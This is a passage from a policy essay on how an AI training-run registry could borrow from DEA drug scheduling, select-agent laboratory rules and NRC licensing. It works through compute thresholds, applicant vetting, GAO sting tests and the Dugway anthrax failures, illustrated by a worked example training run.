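In 1984 Congress let DEA put a substance in Schedule I temporarily, without the full review, if it poses an imminent hazard to public safety. Such an order now lasts two years, and DEA can extend it for one more. The power works well against a drug that officials already know about, but sellers can replace that drug with a new one. In March 2011 DEA used the power on five synthetic cannabinoids, and in 2012 Congress permanently banned several chemical families of them. Sellers switched to compounds such as XLR-11, which fell outside those families, and DEA had to issue another temporary order in May 2013.

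The Analogue Act of 1986 tried to control drugs without listing each one. It treats an unlisted substance as a Schedule I drug if its structure and effects are substantially similar to those of a Schedule I or II drug and the seller intends people to consume it. Sellers therefore print "not for human consumption" on the packets. Expert witnesses can disagree about what counts as similar, and a verdict on a substance in one trial does not bind the next. In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado dismissed charges over a drug called AET because the Act was too vague as applied to it. In 2015 the Supreme Court held in *McFadden v. United States* that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew the drug was controlled, or knew the features that made it an analogue.

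Prosecutors have won convictions under the Act, but its test would be of little use in a registry. A jury decides whether a substance is an analogue after someone has sold it, while a registrant has to know beforehand. A duty to register any model "substantially similar to" the most capable ones would have the same problem. Careful developers would not know whether to file, and that uncertainty would give careless ones a defence for not filing.

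In February 2018 DEA temporarily placed a whole class of fentanyl-related substances in Schedule I. It defined the class by five ways of modifying the fentanyl molecule, so a chemist can check a new molecule against the definition before making any of it. Congress made the placement permanent in the 2025 HALT Fentanyl Act.

In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that law enforcement encounters with fentanyl-related substances had fallen by about 90 per cent, from roughly 7,000 in 2016 and 2017 to under 800 in 2018 and 2019. It is hard to say how much of the drop was due to the class-wide rule, because China, a major source, controlled the same class in May 2019. Ordinary fentanyl, already illegal without a prescription, kept spreading, and overdose deaths kept rising. Some traffickers turned to nitazenes, a family of opioids with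 a different structure.

Scientists bore much of the burden. The class covers a very large number of possible molecules, most of which nobody has made, and some of those tested had little or no opioid effect. A researcher who wants to find out whether a new one is harmless, or useful as an overdose antidote, generally has to satisfy the Schedule I rules first. Congress partly addressed this complaint with the faster research routes in the 2025 Act.

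### An example run

Suppose a developer plans a training run on 32,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second, about 40 per cent of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022. The first stage, pretraining, will take 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well, will take another 4 × 10^25, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26.

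Together the chips do 1.28 × 10^19 FLOP a second, or about 1.1 × 10^24 a day. If training starts on day 0, the run passes 10^25 FLOP on day 9. Pretraining ends on day 72. The run passes 10^26 on day 90, halfway through reinforcement learning, and finishes on day 108.

| Rule | Does it cover the run? | What officials hear, and when |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, from 10^25, if the developer will put the model on the EU market | A notice about the model by day 14, or before day 0 if the developer settled the plan more than two weeks ahead |
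| US Commerce Department proposal, 2024 (never adopted) | Yes, if officials count both stages as one run | A quarterly report, probably before day 0 |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, if the developer intends the full total and has revenue above $500 million | The company's details, around day 0 for a newcomer; nothing new from a company already on the list |
| California SB 53 | Yes, if the developer intends the full total | Nothing about the run as such; summaries of internal risks every three months if the developer is large |
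| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, if the company meets the spending and revenue tests | The company's details, up to 90 days after it first qualifies |

California's definition, which New York's resembles, counts reinforcement learning and is based on how much compute the developer intends to use. Suppose the developer approves only the pretraining on day 0 and waits for the results before deciding on the rest, which is a reasonable way to run a project. It then plans to use 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and neither state's law applies until it commits to enough reinforcement learning to pass 10^26, which could be after day 72. A rule that counted only pretraining would never apply to this run.

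The dates also depend on how fast the chips run in the second stage, because reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating answers, which tends to use the hardware less efficiently. At half the speed, the run would pass 10^26 on day 108 and finish on day 144. A drafter has to say whether the computation used to generate answers counts, because a developer that left it out could report a much smaller total.

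### The case for and against a compute threshold

The main advantage of compute is that a developer can calculate it before the run starts by multiplying chips by speed by time. Officials can also check the figure from outside. The 32,000 chips in the example would draw roughly 45 megawatts with cooling, so the electricity company would know about them too. Tests of a model's abilities have neither advantage. A threshold of 10^26 also exempts almost every university, start-up and hobbyist.

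More compute also tends to produce a more capable model when the methods stay the same. Policy researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that compute should serve as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, with risk judged in later tests. This is much easier to defend than the claim that models become dangerous at exactly 10^26 FLOP.

But training methods keep improving. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of about five to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, a developer could match the example run with less than 10^26 FLOP after about two months, and with less than 10^25 after about two and a half years. Hans Gundlach and colleagues also found evidence in 2025 that much of the measured gain came from methods that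 help mainly at large scale, so small runs have probably improved much less.

Reinforcement learning further weakened the link between training compute and capability. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then among the strongest models, on mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek built R1 by adding reinforcement learning to a model that had taken about 3 or 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That amount is below every threshold in the table, and the example cluster could do it in three or four days. Later in 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier and generally weaker GPT-4.5.

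Developers also put far more compute into reinforcement learning than they used to. In July 2025 xAI said it had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining. A threshold works much better if it counts all training compute, because one that counts only pretraining would miss about half of the total in a case like this.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is harder to deal with. Early in 2025 a team led from Stanford made a model called s1 by training an existing open model on 1,000 questions with worked answers from one of Google's models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips and used about 10^19 FLOP, less than the example cluster performs in a second. The resulting model beat an early version of o1 on competition mathematics, though that is a narrow test and the open model had needed a large training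 run of its own. But no threshold that a government could enforce would catch a run as small as s1's.

Supporters of thresholds can fairly reply that the distilled model had to learn from a larger one. If new abilities appear first in the largest runs, officials can use a registry of those runs to anticipate what smaller developers may be able to do a year or two later. This is probably the best argument for the threshold, though it supports a registry meant to give warning better than one meant to record everyone who has a dangerous model.

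Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem for long. To keep up with an eight-month halving time, officials would have to cut it by almost two-thirds every year. Chips are also getting cheaper, so more developers would cross even a fixed threshold each year, and the registry would fill up with ordinary models.

A second trigger besides compute would help more. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission classify a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk because of its abilities. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025 and before later amendments, covered some models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The s1 training cost far less than that, and the Commission can act only once a model exists. These triggers catch models late, as temporary scheduling catches drugs late, but they catch some that a compute threshold misses.

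A DEA temporary scheduling order also lapses unless officials finish the full review in time, and a similar deadline would suit a compute threshold. An AI agency could be allowed to change its threshold within weeks, with the new figure expiring after two or three years unless the agency has justified it. The agency would then not have to wait five years to correct a bad threshold.

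## Checking applicants and renewals

When a developer files a registration form, an official has to decide how much of it to believe. The two older registries do this very differently. FSAP inspectors visit every new laboratory before it can register. DEA staff look up a new doctor in a few databases, and when the doctor renews three years later, DEA's computer system usually approves the form without any official reading it.

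### Laboratory staff and buildings

When FBI analysts check the records of laboratory staff, they look only for the grounds for refusal that Congress wrote into the statute. They do not try to judge whether someone is reliable. They also check the organisation's name, unless it is a government body.

In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) granted 4,210 approvals after these checks, counting renewals, and refused 18 people, or about one in 235. FSAP reports that seven of the 18 were in the country unlawfully, six had been convicted of crimes that carry more than a year in prison, and three were unlawful drug users. One was under indictment, and one had been adjudicated a "mental defective", the statute's term. Four appealed, and all four lost. From 2015 to 2023, refusals ranged from 10 to 30 a year.

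The low refusal rate is hard to interpret because laboratories presumably avoid nominating people they expect to fail. But the refusals do show that being on the approved list is evidence about whatever the FBI has on record for that person.

The building gets a closer look than the people do, because inspectors go through all of a new entrant's laboratory rooms and documents. The 15 applications under review in 2024 turned out like this:

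| Year filed | Applications | Approved in 2024 | Withdrawn | Still under review at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2022 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2023 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 2024 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

FSAP refused none of the applicants outright. Those who fell short probably kept working on their buildings and paperwork, or gave up. When a laboratory renews its registration, FSAP inspects every registered room again. It approved 21 renewals in 2024.

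### What a records check misses

The FBI and the Justice Department concluded that a trusted insider sent the anthrax letters of 2001. The Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) names Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, as the sole culprit. Investigators used genetic tests developed for the case to trace the spores to a flask that Ivins had made and looked after. They then tried to rule out everyone else with access to it, and cited the unusual hours he had spent in the laboratory just before each mailing. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so the case never went to trial.

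Some scientists thought the FBI had overstated its case. A National Research Council committee reviewed the laboratory work, and its main conclusion is the title of the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011). The committee agreed that the spores belonged to the Ames strain, which Ivins's laboratory held. The Associated Press (2011) reported that the committee's chair called the scientific evidence consistent with the FBI's conclusion "but not as definitive as stated". Investigators had also spent years pursuing Steven Hatfill, another former researcher at the laboratory, before clearing him.

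The case is useful for anyone designing a vetting system, even if the FBI had the wrong man. A panel of mostly psychiatrists later read Ivins's sealed medical records and concluded that his history of mental illness would have disqualified him from a "secret" clearance, and so from working with anthrax, if officials had known of it. He had left that history off his annual medical forms. He did name a psychiatrist he had seen before the Army hired him in 1980, and he signed waivers of his medical privacy, but background investigators never contacted her, the Associated Press reported in *Panel* (2011). In his last months at work, colleagues saw him deteriorating, once with a black eye from a drunken fall, and many did not report it.

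The panel was not neutral, because its chairman had advised the FBI on the anthrax investigation. An article in The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, objected to psychiatrists taking on such a double role and warned that readers might take Ivins's unpleasant traits as proof of guilt. But these criticisms do not much affect the finding that investigators had a psychiatrist's name and never called her.

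FSAP did not check Ivins before the 2001 letters because its checks did not yet exist. He kept his access to anthrax until November 2007, more than four years after the FBI checks began, so he presumably passed one. The Army also gave him a security clearance in 2004. A psychiatric history that has never led to a court finding or a committal would not normally count against anyone under the statute, and the FBI's records would not normally contain it.

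In 2012 the health and agriculture departments added a second layer of checks for Tier 1 agents. A laboratory that holds these agents must now assess each person's suitability before granting access and keep assessing it afterwards. It must also have procedures for staff to report their own problems and those of colleagues, and train staff to use them. The laboratory decides who is suitable, and the rules leave it a good deal of discretion over what counts as unsuitable.

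Both kinds of reporting had failed in the Ivins case. Training and a named person to call probably make a report more likely, but a technician still has to report a senior scientist, and the institution then has to act against someone it may badly need. FSAP publishes the number of FBI refusals each year. A count of people the laboratories themselves turned away or removed from Tier 1 work would be better evidence of whether the suitability rule has any effect.

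### Doctors

A new doctor's application goes to one of DEA's registration specialists. The specialist checks the address and the applicant's answers to questions about past convictions and discipline, looks up the state licence on the licensing board's website, and searches for the Social Security number in DEA's own records. The specialist then searches one DEA database and two commercial ones. If any of these checks turns up a problem, the specialist must pass the application to an investigator. Otherwise the specialist records that the checks are complete and the system issues a registration number, generally without a supervisor looking at the file.

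According to a July 2026 report by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, DEA specialists reviewed 672,363 applications over fiscal years 2022 to 2024. DEA had 81 specialists in July 2025. With that many specialists and 250 working days a year, each would have handled about 11 applications a day, or one every 43 minutes. DEA had six more specialists a year earlier, so the real load was probably a little lighter. Forty-three minutes seems enough for a few database searches, though specialists also give training sessions and answer applicants' questions. Nineteen of the 100 specialist posts were vacant, and DEA had lent investigators to help, an arrangement it called unsustainable.

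Over the same three years, the system approved about 1.5 million renewals with no review by a specialist or investigator. When the auditors asked whether anyone had assessed the risks before DEA turned on automatic approval, DEA officials said that the decision predated the current leadership and that they could not find a documented assessment. Part of the description of how the system screens renewals is redacted in the public version of the audit, but the visible text includes the auditors' concern that DEA relies on the "good faith and veracity" of the people renewing.

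The auditors then picked 300 active practitioners, 30 from each of ten states, and looked up their licences as a specialist would:

- 297 had active state licences and three had expired ones;
- eight had arrests and periods of probation on their state licensing records, and DEA had referred only two of them to an investigator or supervisor as its rules required;
- three others had small errors in their licence numbers.

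The auditors chose the sample by judgement, so these figures can't be extrapolated to all 1.9 million practitioners. The six missed referrals are more worrying than the three expired licences, because DEA's own procedure called for a person to review those files.

An investigation after registration could catch some of what the first check missed. But DEA had fewer than 700 investigators for over 1.9 million practitioners, or at least 2,700 each, and its yearly plan of scheduled investigations did not include practitioners. Investigators mostly waited for complaints and tips, so the tick-box declaration about addiction training also went almost unchecked. Ten of the 14 specialists the auditors interviewed said applicants often contact them about the training requirement.

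DEA accepted all five of the auditors' recommendations but objected to the terms "auto-approved" and "automated renewal process". It argued that renewal is neither automatic nor instantaneous, because the practitioner has to fill in six sections, use details from the current certificate and accept a legal warning about false statements. The auditors replied that they had taken "auto-approved" from DEA's own documents. DEA's description is accurate, but the applicant performs every step it lists.

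DEA also reviewed the six missed referrals in February 2026 and reported no adverse actions over the practitioners' handling of controlled drugs. That is reassuring about the six doctors but does not explain why the specialists failed to refer them. DEA has since included practitioners in its 2026 investigation plan, though it has not shown the auditors how it chose the number to investigate. It blames the vacancies on departures and a federal hiring freeze.

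Congress's auditors had reported similar problems ten years earlier. GAO's *Controlled Substances* (2016) compared about 1.4 million individual registrations from March 2014 with death records, prison records and state licensing data. It found 764 registrants who were potentially ineligible because they were reported dead, had no state authority to handle the drugs, or were in prison for drug felonies. Another 100 raised other concerns, such as an active or recent warrant or a listing as a sex offender. These 864 registrants were about one in 1,600 of those checked.

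The true rate may be higher than one in 1,600, because GAO could only find people it could match. The Social Security Administration could not validate 11,740 of the numbers on file, and another 40,785 people had registered with a business tax number instead. On the other hand, some of the 764 may have had an explanation. The rate is probably low in large part because state boards license and discipline doctors, both before and after DEA hears of them. AI developers have no such boards, so an official reviewing a developer would have much less earlier screening to rely on.

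In 2016 DEA had no process for rechecking a licence or criminal record after the first registration unless the registrant or a state reported a problem. It has since added data from the Federation of State Medical Boards, which show disciplinary action against doctors but do not cover dentists, pharmacists or vets. Since 2021 specialists have had to verify new applicants' Social Security numbers in three databases, but not the numbers already on file. GAO marked all five of its recommendations as implemented, although for one of them, on the power to demand Social Security numbers from everyone, DEA had met congressional staff and no law had followed.

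### Research protocols

Officials read a Schedule I research protocol much more closely than a doctor's registration form. DEA's regulations give the agency seven days to send the application and protocol to the federal health department. Health officials then have 21 days, or 30 for a clinical study, to decide whether the scientist is competent and the research has merit. If the protocol is defective, they tell the applicant what to fix. Once they approve, DEA has ten days to issue the certificate unless it finds a legal ground to refuse, such as a drug conviction or a false statement on the form. These deadlines add up to 38 days, or 47 for a clinical study, though researchers often wait longer.

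Much of an application's value probably comes from its attachments. According to DEA's manual for researchers, an applicant needs state permission and the institution's authority to do the work. A study on people also needs approval from an ethics board and an active filing with the Food and Drug Administration, and a study on animals needs approval from an animal care committee. Anyone buying the drug from outside must give the supplier's name, address and DEA registration number. A scientist who made up a project would also have to fake approvals from several other organisations, and officials could catch the fraud by phoning one of them.

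The reviewers also check whether the work belongs in a different category. A project that makes material for scaling up production, or develops a drug product, counts as manufacturing and needs a different and much more expensive registration. An AI agency would face a similar problem if it regulated research runs more lightly, since a company could say it was training its next commercial model for research.

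### Companies that did not exist

GAO has tested the officials who license radioactive materials by sending them fake applicants, but there is no public record of it doing the same to DEA or FSAP. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues some of these licences and lets most states issue their own. Licensing decisions matter because someone could pack the material around an explosive to make a "dirty bomb".

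For GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007), investigators set up two companies that existed only on paper. One of them applied to the NRC for a licence. Nine days after it mailed the application, an examiner phoned to ask for corrections, including a promise to return the equipment to the company's office before moving it to a new building site. The company had no office or building site, but the investigators faxed the promise, and the licence arrived about four weeks after they applied. The examiner had a list of 12 screening steps, including an internet search for the company, but could skip them if nothing seemed suspicious. The second company applied to a state, but the investigators withdrew the application because the examiner there said she would visit before deciding.

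The NRC suspended its licensing programme when it heard of this. In 2008 it revised its guidance, instructing examiners to stop presuming that unknown applicants were honest and to visit them first. GAO tested the new system in 2015 with three more fake companies, this time renting premises for them and deliberately leaving the premises empty. GAO's 2016 report on the test, *Nuclear Security*, describes three visits with very different results.

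Officials in one office asked for a state business licence, which the company could not produce. The day after the visit, they reported that they could not verify the safety officer's work history, which GAO had made up. Another office wanted to "see everything that is in place right before you go into business". Neither office issued a licence. In the third, the official accepted written and spoken assurances about what the company would build and whom it would hire, and handed over the licence at the end of the visit.

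That third office used a longer and more detailed application form than the other two. It had also received satisfactory marks in every area of its latest NRC review, while one of the offices that refused had recently been under special oversight because of problems with its licensing staff. Neither the length of the form nor the official rating predicted which offices would spot the fraud. White (2016) wrote on the NRC's blog that the outcomes differed because the two offices that refused had followed every step of the procedure and the third had not. The NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation* adds that all three used essentially the same guidance.

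Five applications are too few to give a failure rate, and GAO chose the states partly for convenience. But the tests are much better evidence about vetting than an approval rate, because GAO knew that every application should have been rejected. An AI agency could test itself the same way fairly cheaply.

Better vetting of applicants could not stop them from altering a licence after receiving it. Both times GAO's investigators obtained a licence, they changed the paper copy to allow more material, and sellers accepted it. In the 2015 test, two sellers agreed to supply sources that together reached a more dangerous category than the licence allowed. For GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators forged licences without applying for any, bought radioactive material from two companies, and then refused the delivery. GAO wants sellers of such quantities to confirm each licence with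 the authority that issued it. The NRC's commissioners deadlocked on a rule requiring this in 2024, and GAO still listed the recommendation as open in March 2026. The NRC did change its guidance to address weak vetting, and since 2019 has required an in-person visit to every unknown applicant, according to the updates on GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016).

### Vetting the example run

The developer from the previous section plans to use 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on 32,000 chips over 108 days. Renting those chips at two dollars an hour each would cost about $166 million, so a completely fake company is less of a concern here than it was for GAO's moisture gauges. A shell company with a rich owner is more plausible, such as one that rents computing power for a buyer who would be barred under US export rules. An official would want to know who owns the developer and who is paying.

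If the developer rents compute from a cloud company, the agency should also ask that company directly to confirm the contract, the number of chips and the dates. It should send its decision straight to the cloud company too, because a company that relies on the customer's copy of the certificate could be deceived in the same way as the sellers who accepted GAO's altered licences.

The obvious staff to check are those who could copy the weights or switch off the security around them. That might be 200 people at a company with several thousand employees. At FSAP's refusal rate, the FBI would turn away about one of them. The select agent statute also bars most nationals of countries that the government lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents. AI companies hire heavily from abroad, so they could lose many good people if Congress wrote a wider nationality bar, and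 the bar would do little about an insider like Ivins. A suitability programme run by the employer would cover more of that risk, but an employer that needs its best engineers may be reluctant to exclude them.

The plan itself could follow the Schedule I protocol, with the compute for each stage in place of the quantity of drug. If the review took 38 days, the developer would have to file by day −38. Some of its claims are easy to check by then and others are not:

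| Claim in the plan | Check before day 0 | What officials still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| The company and its owners | Corporate records and a visit | Who controls it informally |
| 32,000 chips at a named data centre | Confirmation from the supplier, and the site's electricity contract | Whether the developer has more chips elsewhere |
| 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 108 days | Chips multiplied by speed and time | Whether the developer will extend the run |
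| Who can copy the weights | The staff list against the accounts on the system, plus records checks | Anyone's intentions |
| Security around the weights | A visit, and an attempt to break in | Whether staff will follow the rules on day 90 |
| Expected abilities of the model | Test results from the developer's earlier models | What the model will really be able to do |
| Safety tests during the run | Named staff, and contracts with outside testers | Whether the company would stop after a bad result |

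The arithmetic check takes almost no work. If the developer had booked the same chips for 200 days, the reviewer would ask what the other 10^26 FLOP was for. The security check takes more work, but it is the closest match to an FSAP inspection, because the controls have to exist before there is anything to steal. The third office accepted only a written promise from GAO to install them later.

An AI agency would receive too few filings to justify approving renewals automatically. Thirty developers filing three plans a year each would produce 90 filings, which one DEA specialist working at the usual pace would process in less than two weeks. A proper review of one plan, including a visit, might take two or three people several weeks. The agency would therefore need a few dozen staff who understand large training runs, and it would have to compete with the developers to hire them.

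## Keeping entries accurate as the work changes

A reviewer who approves a plan knows only what the applicant intended on the day of filing. Scientists then change their experiments, move rooms and hire new people. Renewal is a weak way to catch these changes, especially where a computer approves most renewals, as it does for doctors' DEA registrations. FSAP requires a laboratory to ask for approval before it changes anything on its registration.

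### Approval before the change

Under eCFR's *Registration and related security risk assessments*, an FSAP certificate is valid for only one physical location. Before any change, the laboratory's Responsible Official, who answers to FSAP for its compliance, must submit the revised pages of Form 1. The laboratory cannot make the change until FSAP approves it, and FSAP can ask for more documents or inspect the laboratory before deciding.

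FSAP approved 960 amendments in 2024, about four for each registered entity:

| What the laboratory changed | Amendments |
|---|---|
| Modified a work objective | 551 |
| Added a work objective | 126 |
| Removed a work objective | 117 |
| Safety or security plans, or entry rules for inspectors | 59 |
| Rooms and buildings | 50 |
| Responsible Official | 46 |
| Addresses and other changes | 11 |

A work objective describes what a lead scientist plans to do with an agent, so more than four-fifths of the amendments were about the research itself. Only 15 inspections that year had an amendment as their main purpose, which suggests that officials approved most changes by reviewing paperwork. That seems reasonable when a new project uses a room that inspectors have already seen.

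The amendments keep an entry informative between inspections, as long as scientists report their changes. The Federal Select Agent Program publishes how many amendments it approved, but not how many it refused or how long laboratories waited. Someone drafting an AI rule would probably most want to know the waiting time.

Laboratories file and track amendments through an online system called eFSAP. The system automates many administrative changes, such as updating contact details or removing someone who has left. The figure of 960 excludes these automated changes.

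### Inventories and missing vials

Besides Form 1, which lists what a laboratory may hold, the laboratory keeps an inventory of what it actually holds. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Inventory of Select Agents and Toxins*, a laboratory must record the quantity left in each vial of toxin after every use. An inspector can then compare the record with the vial.

This works less well for living agents. The inventory of bacteria and viruses covers stock in long-term storage, such as frozen vials. A count of vials does not show whether someone has taken a speck from one and grown more. A few drops from the flask that investigators linked to the 2001 letters could have started a new culture without changing the laboratory's count of flasks.

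Laboratories reported nine losses and no thefts in 2024. FSAP attributed eight of the losses to record-keeping errors, such as using or destroying a vial without updating the inventory. In the ninth case, the laboratory recovered the material after the FBI had learned of the loss.

So a loss report usually means that a log is wrong, which is still useful to know because a laboratory with a bad log would have trouble noticing a theft. Carelessness is much more likely than theft, but the eight explanations do not rule theft out, because a careful thief would want the missing vial to look like an unrecorded use. A year without reported losses also proves little about a laboratory that rarely counts its vials.

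Inventories can also be wrong in the other direction. Two of the security matters that FSAP referred to the FBI in 2024 involved agents that were found outside registered space or were missing from the inventory. In January 2024, CDC proposed defining a "loss" as a failure to account for material that the laboratory knew it had, and a "discovery" as finding material that it did not know about.

### Transfers and departures

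FSAP tracks transfers more closely than any other change. Under the agriculture department's version of the rule, an authorisation lasts 30 days but lapses immediately if the facts behind it change, according to eCFR. The recipient must file a form within two business days of receiving the agent and alert officials if the package is more than 48 hours late. A false entry would therefore usually require two organisations to give the same false account.

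FSAP approved 231 transfers in 2024. Laboratories cancelled 47 of them, and three were still waiting to ship at the end of the year. Laboratories completed 188 transfers that year, including seven approved in 2023. Counting every 2024 approval as a shipment that year would have been wrong for about a fifth of them. An AI registry would have the same problem with training runs that developers plan and then drop. Short notices when a run starts and when it ends would fix most of this problem.

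When a laboratory wants to leave the registry, FSAP may inspect it before accepting its proof that no stock remains. Three entities left in 2024, and 105 left between 2015 and 2024. Any that want to resume the work must apply again.

This exit rule would be hard to copy for AI. A laboratory can destroy its last vial in front of a witness, but a developer that deletes a model's weights may still have a copy on a backup drive, and no inspector can prove that it doesn't. The best available substitute is probably a signed list of every place the developer stored the weights, with deletion records and a serious penalty for omitting a location.

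### Live anthrax from Dugway

The select agent rules do not cover dead organisms, according to the eCFR. Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah, relied on this exclusion for years. Its Life Sciences Division grew anthrax bacteria, killed them with gamma radiation and supplied them to laboratories developing defences against biological weapons.

The U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015) describes how the system failed. Between 2004 and 2015 the division prepared 86 lots of killed anthrax. It tested each lot for live anthrax, found none and issued a "death certificate". After that the registry no longer covered the lot, so Dugway could ship it without FSAP's approval and the recipients did not have to register.

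On 22 May 2015 a private company told CDC that it had found live spores in one of these shipments. Dugway still had 33 of the 86 lots and retested them using a new method from CDC. Seventeen contained live spores, in low concentrations. Dugway could not retest the other 53 lots, so the true number of live lots may have been higher.

Samples from the 17 lots had gone to 194 laboratories in all 50 states, the District of Columbia, three US territories and nine foreign countries. GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) counted 575 live shipments. The Defense Department needed several months to trace them, and by July 2015 its review had identified only 86 outside laboratories, according to CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*. Nobody is known to have caught anthrax from the shipments, and the Army concluded that they had posed no risk to public health.

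The Army's investigators could not find a single cause. One weakness was that the test uses up the material it examines, so a laboratory can test only part of each lot. Suppose a lot contains ten live spores, spread at random, and the laboratory tests 5 per cent of it. The chance of missing all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. GAO found that laboratories tested from 1 to 50 per cent of a sample. At 1 per cent the chance of missing all ten spores is about 90 per cent, and at 50 per cent it is about one in a thousand. These figures assume that every live spore in the tested portion will grow, but the Army thought that some damaged spores might have repaired themselves after the test.

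Dugway's staff also handled failures badly. A senior official there told GAO that when a sample still contained live anthrax, staff irradiated it again and retested it until it passed. No one reviewed the method, even after several such failures. The Army found that some staff had manipulated or carelessly prepared the documents that certified the anthrax as dead. In its report, the Army faulted 12 people, including a brigadier general who had earlier commanded the site, according to PBS's *Safety flaws at Army lab led to mistaken shipments of live anthrax*.

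Dugway remained registered until CDC suspended its registration in August 2015, after Army investigators found contamination outside the primary containment in one of its laboratories.

The U.S. Army partly blamed the rule. Anyone holding a single live spore had to register, but a laboratory could prove that a lot contained none only by testing all of it, which would destroy it. The investigators suggested exempting amounts too small to infect anyone. The Army had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its reasoning about testing is mathematically sound.

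### Other failures, and the rules since

Dugway was an extreme case of a fairly common failure. For GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016), auditors asked FSAP how many times laboratories had tried and failed to kill a select agent between 2003 and 2015. FSAP listed ten incidents, and the auditors found 11 more in FSAP's own database. Laboratories had reported all 21, but the reporting form had no field for this kind of failure, so officials could not easily search for it.

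Just over half of the 21 incidents happened at federal laboratories, and eight involved anthrax. Many of the causes were ordinary. At one university, a heating block never reached the right temperature, and staff didn't test the samples before taking them out of containment because they had done the procedure "thousands of times". At CDC in 2014, scientists mixed up two sets of Ebola samples and sent the live ones to a laboratory with weaker protection.

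The most instructive case for AI concerns a chemical buffer. In 2004 researchers reported in a journal that it inactivated certain pathogens. Some laboratories adopted it, and at least one had a policy of using it without testing whether it had worked. Other researchers later found that it failed to inactivate Ebola virus in 67 per cent of samples. FSAP warned laboratories in January 2016, after GAO had raised the problem.

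A January 2017 rule (Federal Register, 2017) tightened the requirements. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* on inactivation, a laboratory must now validate its method in-house, even if the method comes from a journal. It must review the procedure every year and after any failure, and validate it again before using it on a higher concentration.

For each sample, the lead scientist or a qualified stand-in signs a certificate giving the date and method. Nobody may sign it before the procedure takes place, and a copy must accompany the sample if it goes to another organisation.

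Dugway had certificates too, but they showed the same result for every lot, dead or not. The new certificate is better mainly because the laboratory must back it with its own test data. But the scientist who signs it need not have watched the procedure, the recipient can throw its copy away, and the laboratory that did the work has to keep the certificate for only three years. Some of Dugway's lots tested positive as much as ten years after irradiation, so a three-year rule would have let it discard those lots' certificates by then. FSAP recommends keeping the certificate for as long as the material exists, and an AI agency should require this.

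### Amending the example run

The developer in the running example has approval to use 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on 32,000 chips over 108 days. A set of amendment rules for it might look like this:

| Change | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 per cent more compute (about 11 extra days) | Record it in its own log |
| 10 to 25 per cent more compute | Notify the agency within a few days |
| More than 25 per cent more compute (over 27 extra days) | Get approval first |
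| A kind of training that the plan left out, such as reinforcement learning | Get approval first, whatever the amount |
| A new data centre | Get approval first, after a security check |
| Another copy of the weights at an approved site | Record it in its own log |
| A copy sent to another of its approved sites | Notify the agency |
| Weights sent to another company | Get approval first; the recipient confirms receipt |
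| Run cancelled or stopped early | Notify the agency |

The percentages are guesses that an agency would have to adjust with experience. Reinforcement learning needs its own line because a small but important change would fall within a compute margin. If the developer added 10^24 FLOP of training on virology problems, the total would rise by less than 1 per cent, and the extra work would take the cluster under a day.

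The log of copies would be less useful than a laboratory's inventory for detecting theft. An inventory check can reveal a missing vial, but a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place. To notice this, the developer would have to record who opened the files and how much data left the building.

Developers would object that training plans change daily. Engineers restart runs after chips fail, adjust the mix of data and change settings when progress stalls, and no agency could approve all of this in time. Delaying the larger changes could also be very expensive. Suppose the developer had registered only pretraining and decided on day 72 to add reinforcement learning. If the review took 38 days, the total of the Schedule I deadlines, leaving the cluster idle until the answer arrived on day 110 would cost about $58 million at two dollars an hour per chip.

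A developer facing that much paperwork would register the largest and vaguest plan it could on day 0, so officials would learn very little from its entry. I think this is a more serious problem than the paperwork itself.

Most daily changes would fall inside the preset margins and be recorded only in the developer's own log. The original plan could also list optional stages, such as a second round of reinforcement learning, so that officials could approve them before day 0. For any other change, the agency would need a deadline of days rather than weeks. To discourage developers from declaring more compute than they need, the agency could compare the declared compute with the cloud company's bill after each run and question developers who regularly used far less.

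Nuclear regulation already divides changes in a similar way. Under a federal rule reproduced by FindLaw, a licensee may change its security plan without prior approval if the change does not make the safeguards less effective, but it must keep a record of the change for three years. Another nuclear rule, reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires the licensee to work out beforehand whether each change needs a licence amendment. Both rules rely on the licensee's own judgement about its safety, which leaves more room for a convenient answer than a compute margin does.

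FSAP's 551 modified work objectives also suggest that prior approval can work even when plans change often. But biology experiments usually move more slowly than training runs, and an idle laboratory costs much less than an idle cluster.

### Models declared harmless

A developer might also train a small model on the example model's answers, or try to remove the example model's knowledge of dangerous biology. It could then consider the resulting model harmless and declare it outside the rules, as Dugway did with its death certificate.

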